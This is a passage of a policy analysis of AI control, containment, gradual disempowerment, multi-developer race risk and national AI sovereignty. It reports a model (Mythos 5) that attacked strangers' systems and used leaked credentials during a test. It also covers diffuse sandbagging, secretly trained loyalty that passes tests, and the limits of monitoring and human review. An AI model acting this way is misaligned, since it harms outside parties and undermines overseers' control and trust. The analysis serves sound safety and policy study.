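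This explains the order's haste better than its scope. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees, so the government could use the same power to distinguish trusted users from others without relying on nationality. It is also unclear whether the law covers remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from the export control bureau, the latest from 2014, that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. The House passed a bill in January to extend the law to such access.

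The government could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, which makes access almost as good as possession. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet under the rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

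### What would have justified the order

| View | Judgement on the known facts | Evidence that would have justified the order |
|---|---|---|
| Output harm | An overreaction to a minor jailbreak | Tests in which the jailbreak gave attackers serious help that other available models couldn't |
| Broad harm | Probably more harm than benefit | A credible estimate that the attacks prevented would cost more than the shutdown |
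| Alignment | Largely irrelevant | Signs that the model pursued goals nobody intended, with a halt that also covered Americans and Anthropic's own use |
| Independence | A hazard in itself | A danger too urgent for consultation, with equal treatment for trusted allies and a clear way to regain access |
| State authority | A legitimate aim, pursued through a doubtful process | A sound legal basis and an official risk assessment completed before the letter |

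Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for much of this evidence in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions included which technical tests the department had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had judged them all by the same standard, and whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem first.

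The question about other models was the most useful one to answer before acting. Testers could have given GPT-5.5 the code from Amazon's report and compared its answers with Fable 5's. A large difference would have strengthened the case for the order under the output and broad harm views, and given allies a reason to accept a short interruption. But it wouldn't have explained why Americans could keep using the model.

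## Whether people can control a system they have not aligned

Anthropic owned Mythos 5 and could switch it off within hours, but the model still attacked strangers' systems while trying to finish an exercise. Alignment researchers conclude that owning a system, or having the legal right to give it orders, is different from controlling what it does. Others draw the more hopeful lesson that people may not need to know what a system is trying to do if they can limit what it is able to do. Mythos 5 could reach strangers only because it had an internet connection, and according to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute no longer gives models one by default in its cyber tests. Removing the connection doesn't change a model's goals, but it prevents the model from attacking anyone outside the test.

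### Keeping irreversible power away from AI

Shu and Wei (2026) make the most explicit case for limits on AI systems in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. They argue that societies stay safe by preventing any single point of failure from causing irreversible harm, as nuclear command systems and aviation procedures try to do, rather than by eliminating every error. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will always behave correctly, so Shu and Wei would restrict its authority.

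They think AI needs such restrictions more than older technologies did because it has low "deployment friction", which is the cost of reliably carrying out a decision divided by the cost of making it. A better reactor design is useless until someone builds the reactor, whereas a company can copy a better model into thousands of workflows almost at once. In their model, the number of decisions a system makes per period grows by *αC*/*F*, where *C* is its computing budget, *F* is the friction and *α* measures efficiency. If friction falls tenfold, the same budget adds ten times as many decisions.

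Shu and Wei measure a decision-maker's power in two steps. Its decision-energy density is

*E* = *λ* × *ι* × *ρ*,

where *λ* is the rate at which it makes decisions, *ι* is their average impact and *ρ* is their reach, meaning the number of processes or places each decision affects. Its control mass is *E* × *φ*. Here *φ* is the share of its decisions that it may put into effect without substantive reversal from outside. An assistant that only recommends doses has a *φ* of 0, and therefore no control mass, however many doses it recommends. Whoever has the largest control mass is the effective centre of control, which Shu and Wei call the sovereignty node.

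To keep that centre human, they propose three boundaries:

- Irreversible decisions: no AI may carry out a decision that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure or releasing self-propagating code.
- Critical resources: no AI directly controls things like weapons, computing clusters, capital accounts or privileged credentials.
- Self-expansion: an AI's authority to increase its own capacity, permissions or number of copies grows no faster than a small fixed rate, unless somebody outside the system approves.

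A hospital that followed these rules would let its assistant recommend a dose but not start the infusion pump. The assistant couldn't spend the pharmacy's money or give itself access to another ward's records.

Shu and Wei acknowledge that "energy" is a metaphor and that nobody has yet calibrated the model for any sector. There is no agreed unit of impact, for instance, so any numbers put into the formula are only illustrative.

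### A million small risks

The arithmetic behind the first boundary is more solid. If a system takes *N* independent actions, each with a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For a million actions with a one-in-a-million risk each, *P* is about 63%. Five million actions raise it to over 99%. To keep *P* below 1% over a million actions, the risk per action would have to be about one in a hundred million. An organisation that checks only the error rate per action could easily miss how the risk accumulates.

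Suppose the hospital sends every irreversible action to a person, who independently catches nine in ten of the fatal ones. The 63% then falls to about 9.5%, and nobody has to understand the model's goals to achieve this.

Shu and Wei conclude that risk rises with the number of decisions, but this depends on their assumption that the average risk per action never falls below some fixed level. If a new model acts ten times as often and is ten times as reliable, the total risk stays about the same.

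The assumption of independence matters even more for alignment. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a hidden flaw, and is harmless without it. If the flaw is there, every action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible loss. The average risk per action is still one in a million, and the expected number of losses over a million actions is still one, as it would be with independent errors. But the chance of any loss is now only about 0.1%, and if the flaw is there, the hospital should expect about a thousand losses. Independence is a reasonable assumption for an assistant that sometimes misreads a chart, but a wrong goal is more like the hidden flaw because it affects every action and every copy of the model.

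### Testing the theorem

Under Shu and Wei's main result, the "boundary stabilization theorem", every AI's control mass stays below that of the human institution with the highest authority if all three boundaries hold at all times. People would then remain in control without having to prove that the AI was aligned.

A counterexample is fairly easy to construct. Suppose a hospital lets an AI rearrange appointments while its board decides which departments to open or close.

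| Per week | Scheduling AI | Hospital board |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (rate) | 10,000 | 5 |
| Average impact | 1 | 1,000 |
| Reach of each decision | 10 | 1 |
| Share that takes effect without outside reversal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Control mass | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Staff can undo any change to an appointment with a phone call, so the AI makes no irreversible decisions. It controls no critical resources and has no authority to expand itself. All three boundaries hold, yet the AI's control mass is ten times the board's, so the theorem as stated is false.

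If *φ* counted only decisions that staff could not reverse, as a defender might propose, the first boundary would set it to zero for every AI, and the theorem would show only that zero is less than some positive number. Shu and Wei also say that *φ* reflects whether a system activates workflows, which the scheduling AI does thousands of times a week.

Their proof supports a narrower claim than the theorem. It limits an AI's control mass only in "sovereignty-relevant" domains, meaning irreversible decisions, critical resources and self-expansion. The scheduling AI is not a counterexample to this claim because all its decisions fall outside those domains. But the narrower claim is nearly circular. If no AI may make irreversible decisions, then obviously no AI has the most power over them. The proof's further argument, that people keep control because they have to authorise such actions, restates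 the rule.

The rule may still be a good one. Banks don't need a theorem to justify requiring two signatures for a large transfer. But the narrower claim doesn't establish that people remain in charge of the whole system, including the thousands of small decisions that no boundary covers.

Small decisions can also become irreversible together. If undoing one appointment change takes five minutes, undoing a week's worth takes about 830 hours, or a week's work for 21 full-time staff. A hospital that has dismissed its schedulers would not have those staff. Shu and Wei themselves describe how, once a system is part of daily work, other processes adapt to it, the staff who could replace it leave, and going back becomes harder each year. Their definition of an irreversible decision would have to cover the choice to rely on the system as well as each decision the system makes.

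The self-expansion boundary has a similar weakness. It limits how fast an AI's authority to expand can grow, but even slow growth can make that authority very large over time. Setting both the initial authority and its growth to zero would prevent this, but a human would then have to approve every extension.

### Authority and ability

The boundaries mostly concern what an AI has permission to do. Mythos 5 used leaked credentials without permission to get into a company's live database. Privileged credentials are on Shu and Wei's list of critical resources, so the model crossed the second boundary. To work against a system like that, a boundary has to restrict what the system can do, which is a security problem. The newest OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, so a developer can't assume that an ordinary company's defences would contain them.

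Limits also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as the misconfiguration that left Anthropic's own exercises online. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case. The company had classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for about eleven months, until April 2026, it didn't run them on its contractors' conversations. In both cases, people believed a safeguard was in place when it wasn't.

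Human approval can also fail less visibly. A reviewer who has to approve a thousand actions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. Shu and Wei warn that people have only ceremonial control if they merely approve what a machine has prepared, under time pressure and with poor information. They suggest measuring how often people override AI decisions, but a low rate could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that reviewers aren't checking its decisions. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray stream and counting how many they catch. A hospital could similarly add deliberately wrong doses to the AI recommendations its staff review, and count how many they reject.

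Even limits that work are expensive to keep. In Shu and Wei's model, organisations send tasks to whichever decision-maker scores highest on quality divided by cost, plus a bonus for fitting in with existing work. A human scheduler who is right 95% of the time at a cost of 10 scores 0.095 before the bonus, while an AI that is right 90% of the time at a cost of 1 scores 0.9. The AI gets the work, other processes adapt to it, and its bonus grows. The model fits scheduling better than surgery, where one mistake can cost more than a year's savings. But it explains how an organisation could give up its limits through a series of sensible steps, automating recommendations, then low-risk actions, then the handling of exceptions, without ever deciding to hand over control.

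People disagree about whether something like this is happening at Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin objected, among other things, that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks and that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei regarded the use of Claude as ordinary business and the change of policy as necessary flexibility. He pointed to costly decisions that favoured caution, such as delaying Mythos, and argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. That may be true, but Shu and Wei expect organisations to give this kind of competitive reason for weakening a boundary.

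The 26% figure is particularly relevant to self-expansion. A model that does much of the work on its successor is increasing AI's capacity, even if people approve every step and the model has no formal authority to do so. METR found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which is a reason to take this boundary seriously now.

One clear advantage of limits over alignment is that outsiders can check them. An auditor can establish whether a model has a password or can reach the internet. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make structured, standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify. A company could at least make such claims about the limits it places on its models.

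### What keeps the risk low at present

Anthropic relies on both alignment and containment. In its August risk report, the company judges it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour has gone unnoticed. It is less confident that containment, such as isolated test environments and human review of code, would work if such misalignment had gone unnoticed, and it rates catastrophic harm from such a model as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic therefore doesn't treat containment as a substitute for alignment.

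The report also separates reversible from irreversible threats, much as Shu and Wei do. One reversible threat is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. No single action crosses a boundary, but the total effect could be serious if the work was safety research.

In their review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, so it is better evidence of gaps in Anthropic's argument than of the true level of risk.

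A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates why their explanation matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 2% chance that such a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and tries to, and a 40% chance that containment then fails. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.04%. If the next model is much more capable, so that the 2% becomes 50%, the overall risk is 25 times higher, at 1%, even though alignment and containment are as good as before. In practice, containment would probably get worse too, since a more capable model is harder to contain.

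METR's earlier reviews suggest that the margin has been shrinking. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on the limited capability of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, whose risk Anthropic rated very low. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was still very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reports.

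Limits on a system's authority seem to be enough when the system can't overcome them, but the case for relying on them gets weaker as more systems become able to. They are still worth having for more capable models, because they reduce the harm from ordinary errors and give people time to notice a problem. But anyone who argues that limits make alignment unnecessary has to explain how people will enforce them against a system that is better at computer security than they are.

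### Losing influence without a revolt

In all of these cases, an AI system does something its owners didn't want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if that never happens. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well.

Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The larger part, they argue, is that these systems need people to function. Anyone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and customers earn the money to buy it through their own work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even cruel governments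 have had to keep enough people alive and cooperative to do the work.

People can lose influence over companies and governments even if no AI seeks power. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the need for human workers disappears. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them more necessary. A strike has little effect on an employer that doesn't need the strikers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed this process.

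Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their influence shrinks. For example, if the economy grows tenfold and human incomes only double, people's share of income falls from all of it to a fifth, and AI systems increasingly decide how the rest is used. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford basic necessities.

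All three of Shu and Wei's boundaries could hold throughout. People could sign every irreversible order and still be choosing from options that AI systems prepared, in an economy that AI systems mostly run. The unrestricted version of control mass, which made the theorem false, would reflect this change because it also counts small decisions, but the version restricted to critical domains would not.

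Aligning each system with its user wouldn't necessarily help either. A perfectly aligned assistant would help its company replace staff if the company wanted to, and every competitor's assistant would do the same. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Aligned assistants could also help voters see what was happening and organise against it, but only if people acted while they still had economic and political leverage.

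The argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, and a long pause would give institutions time to adapt. People could also own shares in the AI companies, directly or through the state, and live on the income. Oil-rich countries offer some evidence of how governments behave when they depend little on taxing their citizens' work. Several are autocracies, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument would predict, but Norway stayed a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Its example is only partly reassuring, since even Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army.

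The remedies for a gradual loss of control look different from both alignment research and limits on a single system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single agent or event causes it, and predicts that much of the work will happen downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That would involve tax authorities and labour ministries at least as much as AI developers.

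## Whether national control makes the world safer

Most of the bodies that could inspect or stop an AI system answer to national governments. More national control over AI can make one country safer without making the world safer. A country that trains its own frontier model has less to fear from a foreign supplier cutting off access. But it also creates another system that could help someone make a pathogen, and neighbouring countries bear part of that risk with no say in the project.

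### When another supplier helps

A second AI supplier reduces the risk of harm that occurs only if every system fails, but adds to the risk of harm that occurs if any system fails. Suppose a hospital has one domestic and one foreign supplier, and each has a 2% chance of being unavailable on a given day. If the outages are independent, the hospital loses both on only 0.04% of days. But if each supplier instead has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that crosses borders, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 4%.

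National control has other benefits that can extend beyond the border. A government with a working backup is harder to coerce. Voters can remove their own government, but not the head of a foreign AI company. A government with authority over a developer can order it to withdraw a dangerous model, as Washington did in June.

A government's power to block a dangerous model protects the world only if every other government whose developers could release a similar model also blocks it. If five governments each had an independent 90% chance of blocking such a model, the chance that all five would block it would be only 59%.

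McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, want the United States to stay ahead in AI. They argue that safety treaties will never bind illiberal states, that countries cheat when their security is at stake, and that inspectors would need access to models and code that no competitor would grant. This is a good reason to distrust commitments that nobody can verify, but American leadership doesn't protect anyone from an American model that fails. They also cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to create new biological or nuclear threats. Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons makes that research harder to rely on.

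### Several projects, one disaster

If each frontier project had an independent 2% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one disaster among *n* projects would be 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 4% for two projects and about 10% for five. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | One project | Two projects | Five projects |
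|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, 2% each | 2% | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Projects share safeguards, which halves each one's risk | 2% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| About half of each project's risk comes from a common flaw | 2% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| All the risk comes from a common flaw | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Every project after the first has weaker safeguards and a 5% risk | 2% | 6.9% | 20.2% |

Two projects that share safeguards are about as safe as one project. Five projects would each have to cut their risk to about 0.4% to be as safe. Sharing may not be difficult to start. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, quotes one expert who thinks governments could easily help competing developers exchange information and report incidents.

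A common flaw might come from a training method that every developer uses. As with a hidden flaw in a single model, the chance of any failure is lower than if each system had separate flaws, but more systems fail together when one does. The additional failures make no difference if a single failure would already be a worldwide disaster, but a hospital that counts on a second supplier as backup could lose both at once. Shared safeguards can also create a common flaw if every project relies on the same monitor.

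The assumption about weaker safeguards matters most. A country trying to catch up has less time and money for testing, though it could also copy safeguards others have developed. National control doesn't necessarily add a frontier project, since few countries can afford one. Running a stored copy of an existing model creates some risk of misuse but doesn't advance the frontier.

### Why competitors speed up

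The table assumes that a project's risk doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues that drops this assumption. Each competitor has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows development, so the competitor with the highest *c* − *s* wins, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

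Suppose the leading country has a capability of 1 and its rival 0.8. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, the leader wins. The rival can overtake it by cutting safety to 0.6, and the leader can retake the lead by cutting its own to 0.75. If both think losing is as bad as disaster, they can keep cutting until the rival has no safety left and the leader has just under 0.2, the size of its head start. The chance of disaster is then about 80%.

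*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main version of the model, the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at a given speed, so extra companies add risk only by making everyone go faster. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If three companies all follow the same research spending rule, chosen to be best for them jointly, the probability falls to 6%.

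The gap comes from what each company counts as a cost. Gan adds up the danger over time into a cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay would lower *H* by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. For three companies, with *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. Under a common rule, the threshold falls to *r* (0.0025), because no company gains a lead and the companies take into account all the danger they jointly create.

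These probabilities are scenario assumptions and the results calculated from them, not forecasts. The 75% comes from another group's worked example, and Gan chose *κ* so that three companies would race at the assumed speed. The model also covers companies, not countries. A country might race harder than a company because it fears for its survival, but unlike a company, it can impose a common rule on all the developers under its authority. This is a strong argument that state authority can contribute to world safety. No one has that authority over countries, however, and Gan finds that one competitor's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all competitors.

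People seem to respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an unsafe one advanced them by 1.5 steps and paid more but added to their own risk of a setback. Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. For instance, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, but that result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The players were not governments, and each bore the risk of their own unsafe moves. With a pathogen, most of the risk would fall on others, so the incentive to be careful would be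 weaker.

Competition doesn't always make products less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A hospital choosing between two AI assistants has good reason to buy the one that makes fewer mistakes, but much less reason to pay extra for protection against a cyberattack on someone else.

Some of the competitors now want to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. In one pattern of play in the paper's two-company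 model, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety, but the follower always races. A national project that starts late may therefore be the hardest to include in a slowdown. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### Safety standards in an arms race

A race can also change how much risk people accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that this is happening in military AI. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop risk analysis methods during the Cold War. Starr thought experts should measure a technology's risks but society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of living.

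Nobody has set a comparable threshold for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own standards, and have used a supposed race with China to justify adopting AI quickly. General capability tests then replace tests of whether a system is fit for a particular military job. They give the example of Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating AI models, but which ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. They also cite reports that Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls when identifying targets, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic.

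They argue that lower standards can defeat the purpose of the race, because an unreliable model causes military mistakes and gives hackers new ways in. Weak military standards can also spread to civilian infrastructure.

Their evidence comes from official documents, company frameworks and individual cases. It shows weak standards alongside talk of an arms race, but not how much of the weakness the race caused. Their history also suggests that a race doesn't have to lower standards, since Starr worked during one with the Soviet Union. That history supports public accountability, but the public institution in their examples is a military that is rushing. Their doubts about what AI can do for a military are less convincing now that models can break into hardened networks, although skill at hacking doesn't make a model reliable at choosing targets.

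### From competition to conflict

Clancy and Naugle describe how competition over AI could lead to attacks on it. Their qualitative model is a causal loop diagram, a map of which quantities raise or lower others. It starts with cabinets of servers, which need chips, electricity and water. The cabinets in a country's data centres make up its computing power, which determines how many frontier models it can train and how widely it can use them.

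Growth creates shortages, which prompt investment. But power supplies and skilled workers take time to develop, so growth levels off when an essential input runs short. Imported chips, models and talent can postpone the limit. One country's gains prompt its rival to invest more, which alarms the first country in turn. Each can also attack the inputs the other depends on. In March 2026, Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

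Clancy and Naugle propose measuring national power in AI by total computing power and the number of frontier models, and sovereignty by the domestic share of each. A country that uses 20 units of domestic computing power and 30 of foreign, for example, has 40% sovereignty in computing. If the foreign supplier withdraws, its sovereignty rises to 100% while its computing power falls by 60%. A high sovereignty score therefore doesn't mean that a country is secure. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned their preliminary model into a simulation. The model helps explain why countries might race, but it includes only resources and power, not accidents, so it can't be used to judge whether the world gets safer.

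Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that racing for superintelligence could end with a rival ahead, a war, or a system that nobody controls. AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile arsenals, so two governments could each expect to win a war. A government that expects to fall permanently behind might also attack while it still can. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine a nuclear power doing this today, but think it would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American push to get there first could cause China to start racing.

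Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. A promise alone is weak evidence, because a government that planned to overrun its rivals would make the same promise. In the paper's basic model, an aggressive state gains *V* by breaking its promise and incurs a penalty *m*, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Overwhelming power makes *V* very large and leaves other countries with few ways to impose *m*. A new president might also have different aims.

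Restraint looks more achievable if the rival is uncertain whether it will be overrun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighting now would do the rival 20 units of harm and being overrun later would do it 100. It then has a reason to attack if it puts the chance of being overrun above 20%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone enough power to overrun a rival, an 80% chance that the United States would be the one to get that power, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 24% chance of being overrun, which is enough to justify an attack. If reassurance lowers the 60% to 45%, the chance of being overrun falls to 18%, and the rival no longer has a reason to attack.

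One of their proposals is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. Even if American officials could remove the rule fairly easily, it would send a signal. A much more ambitious version would make every American AI system refuse to help overrun another country. Patell and Guest point out several obstacles:

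- Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals.
- A rival would have to verify both how the known models behave and that no secret ones exist.
- Ordinary scientific research by a compliant model could still produce new weapons.
- Each model would have to refuse to help build a successor without the rule, but a rule that nobody can change is dangerous if it turns out to be wrong.

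American procurement policy is another obstacle to reassuring other countries. The Pentagon wants AI for "any lawful use", and the D.C. Circuit majority counted Claude's trained restrictions as part of a supply-chain risk. A model that refused to help overrun a foreign country would have this kind of restriction. To reassure other countries, the US government would have to give up some of the authority over AI that it fought Anthropic to obtain.

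Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an attack, and the idea of keeping American AI chips in a country that could seize them if the United States broke its word. They call these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

### Seizing power at home

Citizens may also need protection from their own government. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every input to AI is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some inputs. He expects strong sovereignty to concentrate control, because governments will direct work to approved institutions with security clearances and the cost of chips and data centres will favour organisations with state backing. As a result, he expects military uses to get more money and attention than medicine or education.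 Frazier argues from incentives and doesn't measure how much concentration has occurred.

In the extreme case, somebody uses AI to seize power. Coups have always depended on soldiers to obey, officials to keep working, and technicians to keep communications running. Any of these people can refuse or warn others. If AI systems did their work, the plotters would only have to control the systems. No army can do without soldiers yet, so the danger depends on how far governments automate their forces and offices.

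A president who lost an election could stay in power by ordering obedient AI systems to keep running the government. A few officers with exclusive access to a powerful model could use it to plan a coup and hack their opponents. An employee of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person before the army bought it. Such a model could pass every ordinary test, as could the prescription assistant that worked only for its grader's approval.

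State inspectors might discover that hidden loyalty, which favours state authority. But a single national programme run by a few officials gives those officials the same opportunity. Independence from foreign suppliers has a similar drawback, because no foreign government could then switch off the country's AI after a coup. A foreign supplier isn't necessarily a safeguard, since it might help the plotters.

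A rule permitting any lawful use offers little protection in a coup, because people then disagree about who has lawful authority. Governments could instead require separate institutions to approve the most dangerous military uses, give courts and legislators access to the records, and have developers train models to refuse orders that bypass constitutional procedures. Some measures that Patell and Guest propose to reassure foreign governments would also help. They suggest fuller reports to Congress on secret weapons programmes and covert operations, because a president can currently limit notice of some operations to eight congressional leaders. They also warn that legal definitions need care. One proposed law on consulting Congress before a war defined a significant conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so a short attack run by AI might not have counted.

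### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers can test many of the assumptions that divide supporters and critics of national control, although they cannot run an experiment to measure the chance of a worldwide disaster. For example, they could test whether different developers' models fail together by giving all the models the same jailbreaks and alignment tests and counting how often they fail on the same ones. Britain's AI Security Institute made a small start with its hacking challenge, in which Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions. The models evidently differed in how often they were reckless in this way, but one challenge provides little evidence about rarer and more serious faults.

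Testers could also compare the safeguards of leading developers with those of national projects trying to catch up. If the national projects' safeguards were just as good, much of the objection to extra projects would disappear. It would also help to know how many national programmes train new frontier models and how many only adapt and run existing ones.

Researchers would need developers' internal records to find out whether racing weakens safety. These records could show how long each company tested its models, which safety problems it left unfixed at release, and whether either changed when a rival moved ahead. Other events can also affect a release, so researchers would need data on many releases to isolate the effect of competition. Governments with authority over AI companies could demand these records and publish comparable summaries without revealing trade secrets.

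The choice between national control and an international limit also depends on whether inspectors can detect cheating. The United States and China could test this before agreeing to any slowdown. Each could hide a training run in one of a few agreed data centres and let the other's inspectors look for it. McBride and Thierer's case against treaties would be weaker if the inspectors usually found the run, and stronger if they repeatedly failed. The trial would not show whether inspectors could find secret data centres, which they would also have to look for.

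## How governments' definitions change what is tested and regulated

A government has to decide what counts as a danger before its inspectors can look for it. Britain and the United States have both changed what they count as a danger since 2023, and have renamed the institutes that test AI models for them. Comparing the institutes' work before and after the renaming is one way to find out whether an official name has practical effects.

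### An order that covered almost everything

The broadest American definition came in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the order as treating everything from civil rights and disruption at work to biosecurity as a matter of safety. The order itself, however, put workers and civil rights in their own sections, apart from safety and security. Its safety and security section required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their red teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

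Wang explains this breadth by calling AI safety a "boundary object", a term vague enough for groups with different aims to cooperate around. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in 1989 in a study of a zoology museum in California. Trappers and scientists there could work together on the same animal specimens even though the trappers wanted money and the scientists wanted evidence about evolution.

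American export controls on advanced chips have worked in a similar way. Wang regards them as mostly about competition with China, but people who worry about extinction could support them too, because they limit who can build the most powerful systems. However, a harsher rivalry with China might increase the risk of extinction, and Wang argues that people overlook this trade-off when both groups use the vague label "safety" for the controls.

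This kind of cooperation gets harder once someone has to test a particular model. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill about incidents that cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A hospital assistant that gave worse advice to some ethnic groups, but couldn't help anyone build a weapon, would fail the Blueprint's standard and pass SB 1047's. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

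### Britain's change from safety to security

Britain's AI Safety Institute had a broad remit when it opened in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, describes the social risks as only part of its focus, alongside chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system.

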